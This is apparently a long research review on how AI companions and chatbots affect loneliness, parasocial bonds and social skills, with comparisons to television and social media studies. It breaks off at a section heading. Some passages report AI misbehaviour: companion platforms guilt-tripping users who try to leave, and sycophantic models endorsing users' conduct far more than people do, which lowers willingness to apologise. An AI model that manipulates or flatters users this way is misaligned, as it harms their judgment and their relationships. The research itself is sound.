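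This effect is close in size to the improvements of 0.09 and 0.06 SD in the trials that paid people to leave Facebook. The agreement could be partly luck, since the outcomes differ and Facebook in 2004 had few of its later features. But the rollout study avoids the main weaknesses of the removal trials. Its students were simply answering a health survey, and at a college without Facebook in 2004, no students were using it. Together, the two kinds of study make a small harm to mental health much more credible than either would alone.

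The evidence on broadband is less consistent. In *Surfing Alone?* (2014), Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann used a mistake by Germany's state telephone company, which in the 1990s gave parts of East Germany lines that later proved unsuitable for broadband. They found no evidence that broadband reduced social capital, and some signs that children in connected homes had more social activities. In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (2022), Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues used Britain's telephone network, laid out in the 1930s, in which internet connections get slower with distance from the local exchange. They found that fast internet reduced civic and political engagement.

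Both comparisons rely on old engineering decisions unrelated to people's social lives, so neither result is easy to dismiss. They may both be right, since a slow connection is enough for messaging friends, while a fast one also brings video and games that compete with an evening meeting. The German and British studies also looked at different years and activities.

### What could serve for AI

Few places got access to AI much later than others, as some towns did with television. ChatGPT became available in most countries at once in November 2022, to anyone with a browser. Some places adopted it faster, but mainly because their people were richer, better educated or more likely to have office jobs, and those places were also changing in other ways. Researchers therefore have to look for events that took AI away from some people, or that gave some people a particular kind of AI first.

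*Outages* are the most frequent. When ChatGPT fails for a few hours, researchers can compare what people do with what they do at the same time on other days. Cheng, Lin and Zhao did this for the stock market in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* and found that trading volume fell during outages, which suggests that some investors were relying on ChatGPT to interpret news. An outage shows what people do when they have no time to adapt, but not whether three years of ChatGPT made them worse at reading a company report. Someone who never learned to read one and someone who prefers to wait for ChatGPT to return would both stop trading. A long series of outages might reveal growing dependence, if the same people doing the same work lost more output in each year's outages than in the previous year's.

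Italy's block on ChatGPT lasted longer, about four weeks, after the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used the code-sharing site GitHub. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round internet restrictions rose. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers with over 36,000 users, found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more during the ban, and that experienced ones did less routine work. Because this was one short event in one country, the results can depend heavily on the choice of sample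 and measure.

Even a large national survey would be too small to test whether the block changed loneliness. Suppose that 10% of Italian adults were using ChatGPT by then and half of them got round the block, so that it stopped 5% of adults from using ChatGPT. If four weeks without it made those people less lonely by 0.10 SD, average loneliness across the country would fall by 0.005 SD. By the earlier formula, $16/d^2$, detecting this would take 640,000 people in Italy and as many in a comparison country. A study would instead need people who were already heavy users and had answered questions before the block, but few Italians had been using ChatGPT for more than four months.

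*Character.AI's limits on minors* are more promising for studying companionship. In November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Researchers could compare the change in loneliness or social contact among users aged 16 and 17 with the change among those aged 18 and 19, who kept their access. It is doubtful that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, because many 18-year-olds had just left home for university, where some made friends and others did not. Data from the previous autumn, when both groups had access, would show how large that difference usually is.

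Even a clean comparison would combine several effects. Some teenagers will have grieved for a character they were attached to, but that grief is an effect of losing a companion and is little evidence of whether having one was good for them. Others will have moved to ChatGPT or lied about their age. The comparison would therefore measure the effect of a ban that people can evade. A legislator considering a ban needs to know that effect, but it would understate the effect of companion chatbots themselves.

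*School rollouts* most closely resemble Facebook's spread through the colleges. If an education ministry gives pupils an AI tutor one district at a time, each pupil gets it along with their classmates, and the later districts can serve as the comparison for a year or two. The ministry could also draw lots for the order, which would make the rollout a randomised trial of whole districts, with no need to assume parallel trends.

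But pupils in the late districts will still have access to AI. If they are like the young people in the Gallup survey, a school tutor would introduce AI to at most 18% of them. For the rest, it would replace or supplement ChatGPT at home with a tool whose use teachers can see. A ministry could use the rollout to decide whether to buy the tutor, and to find out whether pupils who have used it do better or worse in exams taken without it. The rollout could measure the effects of growing up with AI only if it started with children too young to have used AI at home, and if the late districts waited years for the tutor.

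## One-sided relationships with media figures and with chatbots

The studies of television's spread measured exposure in channels or years, but many viewers also grow fond of particular people on the screen. Researchers have studied this since 1956, when the American social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl published an essay on what they called "intimacy at a distance". A television host looks into the camera, chats as if to a friend and appears at the same hour every day. Viewers come to feel that they know the host, who doesn't know they exist. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* notes that Horton and Wohl observed radio and television personalities but ran no experiment. Researchers now often apply their idea to chatbots, so it matters how good the later evidence is and how much of it applies to a figure that answers back.

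### What the questionnaires measure

*Parasocial interaction* happens during exposure to a media figure, as when a widower returns a newsreader's "good evening". A *parasocial relationship* continues after he turns the television off. He misses her when she goes on holiday, and he trusts her account of events more than a stranger's. In *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020) pooled four decades of research on these bonds and found only a moderate correlation between interaction and relationship, so a study of one is a poor guide to the other.

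The most common questionnaire, the PSI Scale from the 1980s, blurs this difference. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (Schramm, Liebers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 281 studies published between 2016 and 2020, more than in the previous 60 years combined. Of these, 86 used the PSI Scale.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted the PSI Scale for chatbots. One statement is that the companion "makes me feel comfortable, as if I am with a friend". They also used a newer scale of mutual awareness, with statements such as "I had the feeling that the AI knew I was there". Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale.

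The statement about awareness means something different when the figure is a chatbot. The widower is mistaken if he feels that the newsreader knows he is there. But Replika does respond to what he types, so he would be partly right to agree with the statement about Replika. Higher scores for Replika than for a newsreader therefore don't show that people have more illusions about chatbots.

### Replacing friends or adding to them

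The main dispute is whether people form these bonds because they lack friends or in addition to the friends they have. If the bonds make up for missing company, lonely people should have stronger ones, and some surveys find this. *Adaptation of Parasocial Relationships in Social Media Scale*, for example, reports a link between loneliness and bonds with media figures, partly mediated by dissatisfaction with life, and interprets it as compensation.

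A meta-analysis by Tukachinsky and colleagues found no significant relationship between social deficiencies and the strength of people's bonds with media figures. They see this as support for the view that these bonds extend people's social lives rather than replace them. Stein points out in *Feeling better* that the same meta-analysis found a strong association with more immediate social needs, such as wanting company on a particular evening, which people who aren't lonely in general may still have.

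The lack of correlation between loneliness and being a fan doesn't rule out compensation, because loneliness can lead people to become fans while being a fan makes them less lonely, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose a widower follows a soap opera because he is lonely, and this lowers his loneliness score from 2.6 to 2.3. If his neighbour, who never watches it, also scores 2.3, they will look equally lonely in a survey, even though the soap helped him. Displacement is possible too, since people with plenty of friends could be skipping evenings out to watch.

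The evidence on social media influencers is just as hard to interpret. *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) pooled 17 studies. People who were more involved with influencers tended to have higher well-being (a correlation of 0.42) but also more social media addiction (0.33). Fourteen of the studies were one-off surveys and only one was an experiment, so these correlations may have other explanations. Contented people may enjoy influencers more, and people who are always online have more opportunity both to form bonds with influencers and to become addicted to social media.

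The field relies mainly on one-off surveys. In Schramm and colleagues' review, 59% of the studies were surveys and 25% were experiments. Few studies followed people over time, and even the studies of binge-watching didn't question viewers repeatedly. Of the studies with participants, only about 1% focused on older adults and about 3% on adolescents.

The closest long-run evidence is on problematic media use, which only partly overlaps with parasocial bonds. *Loneliness and Problematic Media Use* pooled longitudinal studies and found a correlation of 0.29 between problematic use and later loneliness, but estimates from the studies' statistical models averaged only 0.09. Such models usually adjust for how lonely people were at the start, so most of the simple correlation probably reflects differences that already existed. One-off surveys of parasocial bonds may exaggerate the bonds' effects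 for the same reason.

### Comfort from a favourite programme

Experiments are better at showing whether these bonds meet a social need, but they measure effects only over minutes. In *Social surrogacy*, Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg (2009) proposed that a favourite television programme can substitute for company. They first surveyed 701 students, according to the University at Buffalo, where Gabriel taught. The students reported feeling less lonely while watching their favourite programmes.

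Three experiments followed. In one, the researchers aroused some students' need to belong, and those students wrote longer essays about their favourite television programmes. In another, writing about a favourite programme for up to six minutes protected students' self-esteem and mood after a reminder of trouble in a close relationship, though the result for feelings of rejection was only a trend. In the last, thinking about favourite programmes made words related to rejection come to mind less readily.

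Derrick and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The blog Neurocritic (2009) pointed out that the students thought about the programmes but did not watch them. A bigger limitation for long-run questions is that the experiments did not track what students did afterwards. A student who feels better after thinking about a soap opera might be calm enough to ring a friend and make up, or might no longer feel the need to. The trials that found relief after a single conversation with a chatbot have the same limitation.

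### Which findings apply to chatbots

Some assumptions behind parasocial research hold for AI and others don't. One that seems to hold is that people can bond with a figure they know isn't a real friend, as fans do with fictional soap characters. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially and found that people could have a deep bond with it without attributing a mind to it. Closer bonds went with a much stronger sense of care and belonging but had only a weak link with loneliness. This resembles Stein's reading of the research on media figures and shares its weakness of relying on one-off survey data.

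The assumption that the figure never responds to the individual clearly fails for chatbots. Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 users for *Interpersonalized Affordances* and argue that parasocial theory describes attachment to a fixed figure, whereas an AI companion replies to each user and builds a history with them. Replies seem to matter even with celebrities. Schramm and colleagues report a finding by Bond that adolescents had stronger bonds with media figures who had replied to them or reposted them on Twitter. The keenest fans probably also write more often and so get more replies, which could partly explain this finding. Still, we should expect some bonds with chatbots to be stronger than bonds with television characters.

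The fact that television characters add to friendships is therefore weak evidence that chatbots do too. The widower can't ask a soap character for advice, so she doesn't compete with his friends as a confidant, but Replika might. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers in which a third reported choosing an AI companion over a real person for an important conversation. Those conversations replaced human ones, though the teenagers may not have talked to people less overall.

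Viewers also have television figures in common. The widower can discuss last night's episode at his card club, and a sense of community among followers helps strengthen their bonds with influencers. His history with Replika is private, and although he could join an online forum for Replika users, his friends at the club have never met the character he talks to.

In one respect a chatbot is more one-sided than a newsreader. The newsreader has a life of her own, although the widower has no part in it. Replika has no life outside the conversation for him to join, so it can't bring him along to a birthday party or ask him to help move a sofa. "Parasocial" is a misleading word for the interaction, which goes both ways, but it partly fits the relationship. Sahandi and Banks object to treating such bonds as "parasocial mimicry", because people's experience of them is real. That is fair, but a bond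 can be real to the widower and still not give him anyone to call when he needs a lift to hospital.

### Four weeks with a new chatbot

Hwang and colleagues tried to observe a bond as it formed. They surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI about their own companions. Then 110 of these users began four weeks of weekly chats with "Study Bot", a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that had access to their earlier sessions.

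In the survey, people who saw their companion as more capable of thinking and acting felt more as if they were with a friend, engaged with it more, and reported more attachment and dependence. The team tested 840 chains of this kind, each with four links, and all were statistically significant except those involving the emotional tone of what people disclosed. These results give less support for a sequence than they appear to, because when people answer many questions about closely related feelings in one sitting, most of their answers will correlate. About half of the chains were still significant after the team swapped the two middle links.

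The weekly chats are more informative. The table shows how many points lower Study Bot's average rating was than that of people's own companions, on the seven-point scale.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like being with a friend (PSI Scale) | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Mutual awareness | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
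| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that people's feelings about Study Bot and their own companions began to converge from the third week. But on the PSI Scale the gap was slightly larger in the fourth week than in the first, so the convergence mostly reverses a widening in the second week. People who engaged less with the bot were also more likely to drop out, and only 84 remained at the end, which would push up the later averages. The team fitted a curve to the ratings and predicted that most gaps would close within two to four more sessions. Extended a few weeks beyond that, the same curve implies that people would like Study Bot far more than the companion they had chosen for themselves.

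Mutual awareness showed no significant gap in any week. We would expect this if the scale mostly measures whether a chatbot responds, since any chatbot does.

Everyone in the study already had an AI companion, and people's ratings of that companion strongly predicted their ratings of Study Bot. They may have brought an existing habit to a new product, so we can't tell from the results how quickly the accountant would become attached to ChatGPT. The study also didn't measure whether participants saw less of other people.

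### Attachment and its four markers

Julian De Freitas proposes a different framework in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Attachment theory began as an account of infants and their parents, and psychologists later extended it to adults. An attachment has four markers. People try to stay close to the attachment figure (proximity maintenance), suffer when they lose it (separation distress), turn to it for comfort (safe haven), and draw enough security from it to do other things (secure base).

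De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. In a similar study, ChatGPT users ranked it below every human relationship. The framework therefore probably applies better to people who use AI companions than to people who use ChatGPT. The loneliness trials provide evidence of comfort.

The secure base matters most for friendships, because a widower who drew confidence from Replika would be more likely to go back to his card club. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for it is the most tentative. That evidence includes the six-week study of a wellness companion, in which students also came to feel more connected to their university, and users' reports that a companion had helped their relationships.

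De Freitas also suggests how attachment to a companion could displace people. A companion can act as though it needs the user. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when someone tried to leave, such as making the user feel guilty for neglecting the character. The widower might then give Replika some of the care he would otherwise have given to a friend or a grandchild. If this is right, future studies should find that users who feel responsible for their chatbot withdraw more from other people than users who only want comfort from it.

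### What grief for a lost chatbot shows

Researchers can also measure a bond by how people react when it ends. In 2004, Jonathan Cohen reported that Israeli television viewers with stronger bonds expected to be more upset if their favourite character went off the air. Later studies looked at real losses. Schramm and colleagues describe one by Hu in which viewers who had felt closer to a television star were more upset by a scandal involving the star. Studies of such "parasocial break-ups" made up 7% of the research from 2016 to 2020, compared with 1.5% before.

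Chatbot companies have caused similar losses by changing their products. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored the old model for paying users after protests. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises work by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues that compared Reddit posts from before and after each change. Both changes provoked a backlash, but the posts about Replika showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show such distress and to long for the old version.

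People who didn't mind the changes had little reason to post, so we can't tell from Reddit how common the grief was. The two events also differed in ways unrelated to attachment, since Replika removed a feature and OpenAI supplied a new model.

The team also checked whether users were grieving or merely annoyed at a worse product. They asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing the companion as at losing the other products, but to mourn it more than anything on the list except a pet. These answers are forecasts, like those of Cohen's television viewers, and people tend to overestimate how long a loss will upset them.

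Grief like this is good evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show that the chatbot had displaced anyone. A man can be heartbroken when his dog dies even though the dog never came between him and his friends, and walking it may have helped him meet people. People who used a chatbot to make up for relationships they already lacked would also be distressed to lose it.

Researchers could use a change like Replika's to test whether users' contact with people recovers, as the displacement hypothesis predicts, if they were already recording how often users saw others. They would also need a comparison group whose companion app stayed the same, and would have to follow both groups for months, because someone grieving for a chatbot may avoid everyone for the first few weeks.

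## Whether talking to AI builds or weakens social skills

If Replika shut down and the widower went back to his card club, he might get on with the other players better or worse than he used to. Social skill is how well he interacts with other people, confidence is how well he expects to do, and sociability is how much he wants company. A year of pleasant chats with Replika could raise his confidence without improving his social skill.

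Research on companion chatbots often measures users' social confidence but not their social skills. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* and found that some had gained social confidence while others risked becoming more isolated. A survey like this can't show whether the users who gained confidence also improved in ways their friends would notice.

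### Instruments and their blind spots

Self-report is the cheapest method, but people are poor judges of their own social skill. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 American adults to comfort a chatbot that played someone with a personal or work problem. In 87% of self-ratings, participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while an AI judge rated only 9% as having done so effectively. The judge may have been strict, but that wouldn't explain why self-ratings accounted for at most 2.7% of the variation in performance. Standard empathy questionnaires accounted for at most 0.4%.

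*Ratings by teachers or classmates* draw on months of contact. But teachers tend to compare each child with the rest of the class, so the ratings might not change if every child's skills declined at the same rate. Classmates see how a child behaves in the playground, though they may confuse skill with popularity.

*Emotion-recognition tests* have right and wrong answers. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people look at photographs cropped to show only the eyes and choose which of four words describes the emotion. The test doesn't measure how people respond to the emotions they recognize, and someone who sees at once that a friend is upset may still say the wrong thing.

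*Observed conversations* come closest to the definition. Researchers record a short conversation and score it, for instance by counting the questions someone asks and judging how well they start and end it. But a few minutes with a stranger may not resemble an argument with a brother, and people often improve on a second attempt anyway. *A randomized controlled trial to examine the effectiveness of the Dutch version* reports on PEERS, a training programme for teenagers that does not use AI. Those who took it got better at starting and ending conversations, which would have made PEERS look effective if there had been no comparison group. But teenagers in a different programme also got better at both, and overall conversation scores did not improve significantly more with PEERS.

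### What a person adds to a team

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, found a way to measure social skill by its results. They first tested people individually on three kinds of task: memory, pattern recognition and finding the maximum of an unknown function. They then put them in random teams of three to do similar tasks together, and used the members' individual scores to predict how well each team should do:

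$$G_{gk} = \alpha_k \sum_{i \in g} X_{ik} + \varepsilon_{gk}$$

Here $G_{gk}$ is the score of team $g$ on task $k$, $X_{ik}$ is the individual score of member $i$ on that task, and $\varepsilon_{gk}$ is how far the team scored above or below its prediction. The team's overall surplus, $T_g$, is the average of $\varepsilon_{gk}$ over the three tasks. A person's "team player" index is the average surplus of all the teams they joined.

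Suppose the accountant works in four teams. Three beat their predictions by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 SD, and the fourth falls short by 0.2 SD. Her index is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.1. One good result could be due to her teammates, but they change each time, so if her teams keep beating their predictions on average, she is probably the reason.

The experiment covered 255 people in 343 teams. A person with a 1 SD higher index raised their team's score by about 0.13 SD, around 65% of the effect of being 1 SD better at the task itself. The index was correlated with scores on the eyes test (0.16), but not significantly with IQ, agreeableness or extraversion. The lack of a significant correlation with extraversion is a good reason to distinguish sociability from social skill.

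Four teams are too few to give a reliable score for any one person, though they could be enough for comparing the averages of large groups. On a code-breaking task that Weidmann and Deming had held back as a check, teams with a higher average index did better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.185). The method also only covers strangers solving puzzles together, so it doesn't measure skills such as keeping a friend for decades or apologising to one.

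### What screens did to children's social skills

Before chatbots, people had similar worries about screens. In *Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills*, Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues (2014) tested 51 children aged 11 to 13 at the start and end of five days at a nature camp without phones, computers or television. The comparison group was 54 children from the next year's class at the same school, who had an ordinary school week.

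| Test | Camp: before | Camp: after | School: before | School: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in judging 48 faces | 14.02 | 9.41 | 12.24 | 9.81 |
| Emotions identified in videos without speech | 26% | 31% | 28% | 28% |

On the faces test, the campers' errors fell by 2.18 more than the other children's. But the campers had made 1.78 more errors on the first test, so most of that improvement was catching up. They took the first test just after getting off the bus to camp, which may have made them do worse. The result for the videos is a little stronger, since the campers started behind and finished ahead.

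Uhls and colleagues didn't randomly assign the children to groups, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of going without screens from those of living in a group or being in nature. The study is weak evidence that spending a few days in constant company improves children's ability to read emotions, and weaker evidence that screens had impaired it.

*Kids These Days* (Downey and Gibbs, 2020) compared teachers' and parents' ratings of the social skills of American children who started school in 1998 and in 2010, and found no evidence of the decline that would be expected if screens were steadily eroding those skills. In BYU's *Is too much screen time for kids making it harder to talk*, Gibbs says that the ratings, if anything, rose slightly. Within each generation, the skills of heavy and light screen users developed in much the same way, but children who went online for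 games or social networking many times a day had lower ratings. They may have lost practice with other children, or they may have gone online because they already found other children difficult.

Teachers' ratings of interpersonal skills in kindergarten were fairly consistent for the 2010 group. *Socioeconomic, Ethnic, Racial, and Gender Gaps in Children's Social/Behavioral Skills* (Downey, Workman and von Hippel, 2019) gives their reliability as 0.86 to 0.87, where 1 would mean no random error. But consistent ratings can still drift if teachers come to expect less of five-year-olds. Experienced teachers remember earlier classes, so a dramatic decline in skills should have shown up anyway, though a small one might not have.

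### Whether rehearsal carries over to people

Talking to AI could improve social skills by giving people practice, or weaken them by taking the place of difficult conversations. It could also lead people to expect others to be as agreeable as a chatbot.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that 18% of the American teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had used AI companions to practise social interactions. The evidence that AI can teach social skills is good, but most of it comes from tests with another chatbot, and conversation alone doesn't seem to be enough to teach them.

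In a study by Kumar and colleagues, participants each had three four-minute conversations with chatbots playing people in distress. Some got written feedback from an AI coach after the first and second conversations, some watched two short videos by a human coach, some got both and some got neither. Performance rose by 0.98 SD with the AI coach. The two videos, which lasted 92 seconds in total, raised it by 0.55 SD, so much of the benefit may come from being told what to do, such as asking questions before giving advice. Among participants who got neither the feedback nor the videos, 2.9% reliably improved and 1.6% reliably got worse.

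Practice without feedback can weaken social skills. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with AI-simulated patients, with or without AI feedback. Those who got feedback asked better questions and were better at reflecting back what patients had told them. Those who didn't became about half a standard deviation less empathetic over the 75-minute session.

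Louie and colleagues plausibly attribute this to how their simulated patients reacted. The patients objected to unwanted suggestions, and counsellors in both groups made fewer of them. But the patients reacted the same way to empathetic and unempathetic replies, so the counsellors without feedback had no reason to keep trying to be empathetic. If this is right, people learn from a chatbot the behaviour its reactions reward. Replika's replies stay friendly whatever the widower types, so he gets no sign that he has been boring or rude.

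Neither experiment shows that the gains carry over to conversations with people. In Kumar and colleagues' study, participants talked to chatbots minutes after the coaching, and an AI judge scored them on the same six behaviours that the AI coach had taught. Human raters who compared pairs of transcripts mostly agreed with the judge when the gap in quality was large. The team estimates that an outside observer would prefer a coached participant's later conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the person who needs comforting may judge it differently from someone reading a transcript. Kumar and colleagues also cite promising work on AI coaching for conflicts in personal relationships. Whether those gains carry over is also an open question, since a simulated partner can't stay angry for days.

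The most relevant trial tested Noora, a chatbot built by Koegel, Lam and colleagues at Stanford, with autistic people. Noora makes a statement, asks the user to respond and gives feedback on the answer. The team randomly assigned 30 people aged 11 to 35 either to respond to ten statements a day, five days a week, for four weeks, or to wait. Koegel told Stanford University (2025) that much research shows autistic students improving at a program but "doesn't show that it generalizes to real life", so her team also recorded participants in natural conversation before and after the training. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, reports that Noora significantly improved empathetic responses. PsyPost's *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication* presents the benefit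 as extending to conversation in person.

The Noora trial is therefore evidence that rehearsal with AI can carry over to interactions with people, but it had only 15 people in each group. At that size, the earlier formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 1 SD, so a significant result may well overstate the true benefit. The waiting group also did nothing, so a workbook might have worked as well. And Noora is much closer to a set of flashcards than to Replika, because its designers wrote the scenarios in advance and deliberately avoided open-ended conversation.

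Transfer may also depend on the skill. *Social skills training using multiple humanoid robots*, a study of autistic people, reports gains in sociability that carried over to everyday settings but no improvement in empathy. Other projects have not measured skill. In *SocialWise* (2026), 34 users rated an AI conversation coach for autistic people 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness, and all of them would recommend it. Kumar and colleagues' participants were poor judges of their own performance, so these ratings are little evidence that anyone's conversations improved.

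### Hard conversations that no longer happen

A widower can tell the chatbot Replika that his daughter never rings, instead of telling her. This would weaken his social skills only if AI replaced some of his conversations with people, those conversations exercised a skill, and the skill faded without them.

There is some evidence that using AI assistants reduces the time people spend with others. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people saw others more often when they gave up the assistants. Some teenagers take important conversations to AI companions instead of people, and those conversations are probably the most useful practice for social skills. An accountant loses less practice if she replaces her colleague with AI only for routine questions, such as which form to use.

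The last step is the least certain. An adult who has comforted friends for decades is unlikely to forget how in a year. Children are still learning, but they also spend most of the school day with other children, which may be why Downey and Gibbs found no general decline in social skills even as screens spread. On that reasoning, half an hour a day with a chatbot should matter little. The children most at risk would be those who spend most of their free time with one, or who use it to avoid the situations they find hardest. Hu found that feeling supported by chatbots predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which would fit avoidance, but anxiety doesn't measure skill either.

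### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

AI models are more agreeable than people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models, when asked for advice, endorsed what the person had done 49% more often than human respondents did. The questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

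Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with an AI model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Participants whose behaviour was endorsed were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had been endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had been criticised.

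The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain their effect. Participants still rated them as better, trusted the AI more and were more likely to want to use it again. In one experiment, the team told some participants that the reply came from a person, and flattery had about the same effect on their willingness to apologise. A flattering friend could therefore do as much damage, but few friends are as flattering as these models or available at any hour.

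The study compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

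Cheng and colleagues mostly measured people's intentions after a single exchange. Someone who doesn't want to apologise may still know how, so the result is about motivation rather than skill. It also doesn't show that agreeable chatbots make people less tolerant of friction with other people in general. Evidence for that would be, for example, the widower taking offence more quickly when his card partner criticises his play, after months of using Replika, which never criticises anything. The nearest test is Kirk and colleagues' trial of warmer, more flattering models, whose null result for social health counts against a large effect within a month. But that trial didn't observe how anyone behaved in a disagreement.

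### A test after a year of use

None of these studies measured how well people interact with others after a year or more of using AI. Participants in the year-long panels reported on their isolation and well-being, and the trials that scored people's conversations lasted from about an hour to four weeks.

In a better test, researchers would recruit adults who don't yet use a companion chatbot and randomly divide them into three groups for a year. One group would get a free subscription to an agreeable companion, one would get an AI coach that gives frank feedback on practice conversations, and one would get neither. All three would keep their usual assistants, because few people would give those up for that long. Researchers would compare people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the AI they were given (intention-to-treat analysis).

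At the start, after a year, and some months after the subscriptions ended, each participant would have three recorded conversations with trained strangers who didn't know the participant's group. The stranger would be friendly in one conversation, upset in another, and in the third would disagree with the participant about something that mattered to both. The strangers and independent judges would rate each conversation. Partners and topics would change each time to limit the benefit of having done the test before. Friends or colleagues could also rate participants, to check whether the results hold outside the laboratory, and a separate questionnaire would cover confidence.

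The three routes predict different results. If rehearsal works, the coached group should handle the upset stranger better than the other groups, and still do so after the coaching ends. If loss of practice matters most, the companion group should do worse in all three conversations, especially members whose contact with people fell. If the companion has changed its users' expectations, they should manage the friendly conversation as well as anyone but give up or lose their temper sooner in the disagreement.

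Detecting a difference of 0.2 SD in conversation scores would take about 400 people per group, or about 530 to allow for a quarter dropping out. Weidmann and Deming's team tasks would be useful to add but less sensitive. If 400 people from each group worked in four teams each, always with others from their own group, the smallest detectable difference in team scores would be about 0.17 SD at best. Each member adds only 0.13 SD to the team's score per standard deviation of social skill, so everyone's skill would have to fall by about 0.4 SD to produce a detectable difference.

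A trial of adults would still miss any effect on people learning these skills for the first time. To study children, researchers could use the staggered introduction of an AI tutor across school districts and record the same conversations, with a classmate in place of the trained stranger. They would have to record the first round before the tutor arrived.

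## Measuring change in whole social networks

Trials and panel studies measure people one at a time, but one person's use of AI can also affect their friends. If a widower gives up his card club to talk to Replika, the other players lose a partner, including those who have never used AI. A study of chatbot users would miss their loss. To detect it, researchers have to count the ties in a whole group or population, then estimate how much of any change AI caused.

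### Counting ties

Researchers usually measure social networks with a name generator, a survey question that has people list others with whom they have a certain kind of contact. The best-known one is in the General Social Survey (GSS), which has interviewed new samples of American adults since 1972. Respondents name the people with whom they discussed matters important to them in the past six months. The interviewer writes down first names or initials, then asks about up to five of these people, including how often the respondent is in touch with each and whether they know one another.

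The people named are not always close friends. Marsden, Fekete and Baum (2019), in *Contributions of the General Social Survey to Egocentric Network Research*, describe an online survey in which fewer than half of them also appeared when respondents listed the people who were important to them. Someone with a health problem may discuss it with whoever knows about it or happens to be there. In a Dutch study that asked about practical help as well as important matters, respondents named only about 30% of the same contacts seven years later. So if the accountant loses a confidant after she starts using ChatGPT, that alone is not evidence that ChatGPT had an effect. Researchers need to test whether users replace lost confidants less often than they otherwise would.

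*Support questions* are quicker. *Decreasing Social Isolation to Enhance Mental Health among Older Adults in China* uses the Lubben Social Network Scale, which asks how many friends people can talk to about private matters and how many they could call on for help. Other surveys ask how many friends people have, but the answer depends heavily on the wording. In 1998, the median American in the GSS reported four good friends. In 2002, the survey asked separately about close friends at work, in the neighbourhood and elsewhere, and the median total was eight, though friendships had surely not doubled in four years. Researchers now also need to specify in such questions that an AI doesn't count as someone to talk to.

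*Time diaries* avoid that confusion. People record what they did during a day and who was with them. Phone prompts can collect the same information in the moment. In *Quality over Quantity*, a study of loneliness and daily interactions, researchers asked participants at each prompt who they were with, then calculated the share of prompts at which each person was alone. An evening with Replika would count as time alone, but so would an hour on the phone to a sister.

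*Phone and message records* show who contacted whom and when, without relying on anyone's memory. But they miss in-person conversations, and if a group of friends moves from text messages to another app, the records will look as if the friendships had ended.

Asking people whether AI has replaced their friends is less reliable than counting their contact with friends. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* (Xiao, 2026) surveyed 843 users of AI companions aged 18 to 29. Heavier users were much more likely to say that AI had replaced time with others (a correlation of 0.44), but they reported seeing friends and family only slightly less often (−0.11). Some of the first correlation may come from overlap between the questions, since people who say they often chat with AI are already partly agreeing that it has taken time from something else.

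### The dispute over Americans' confidants

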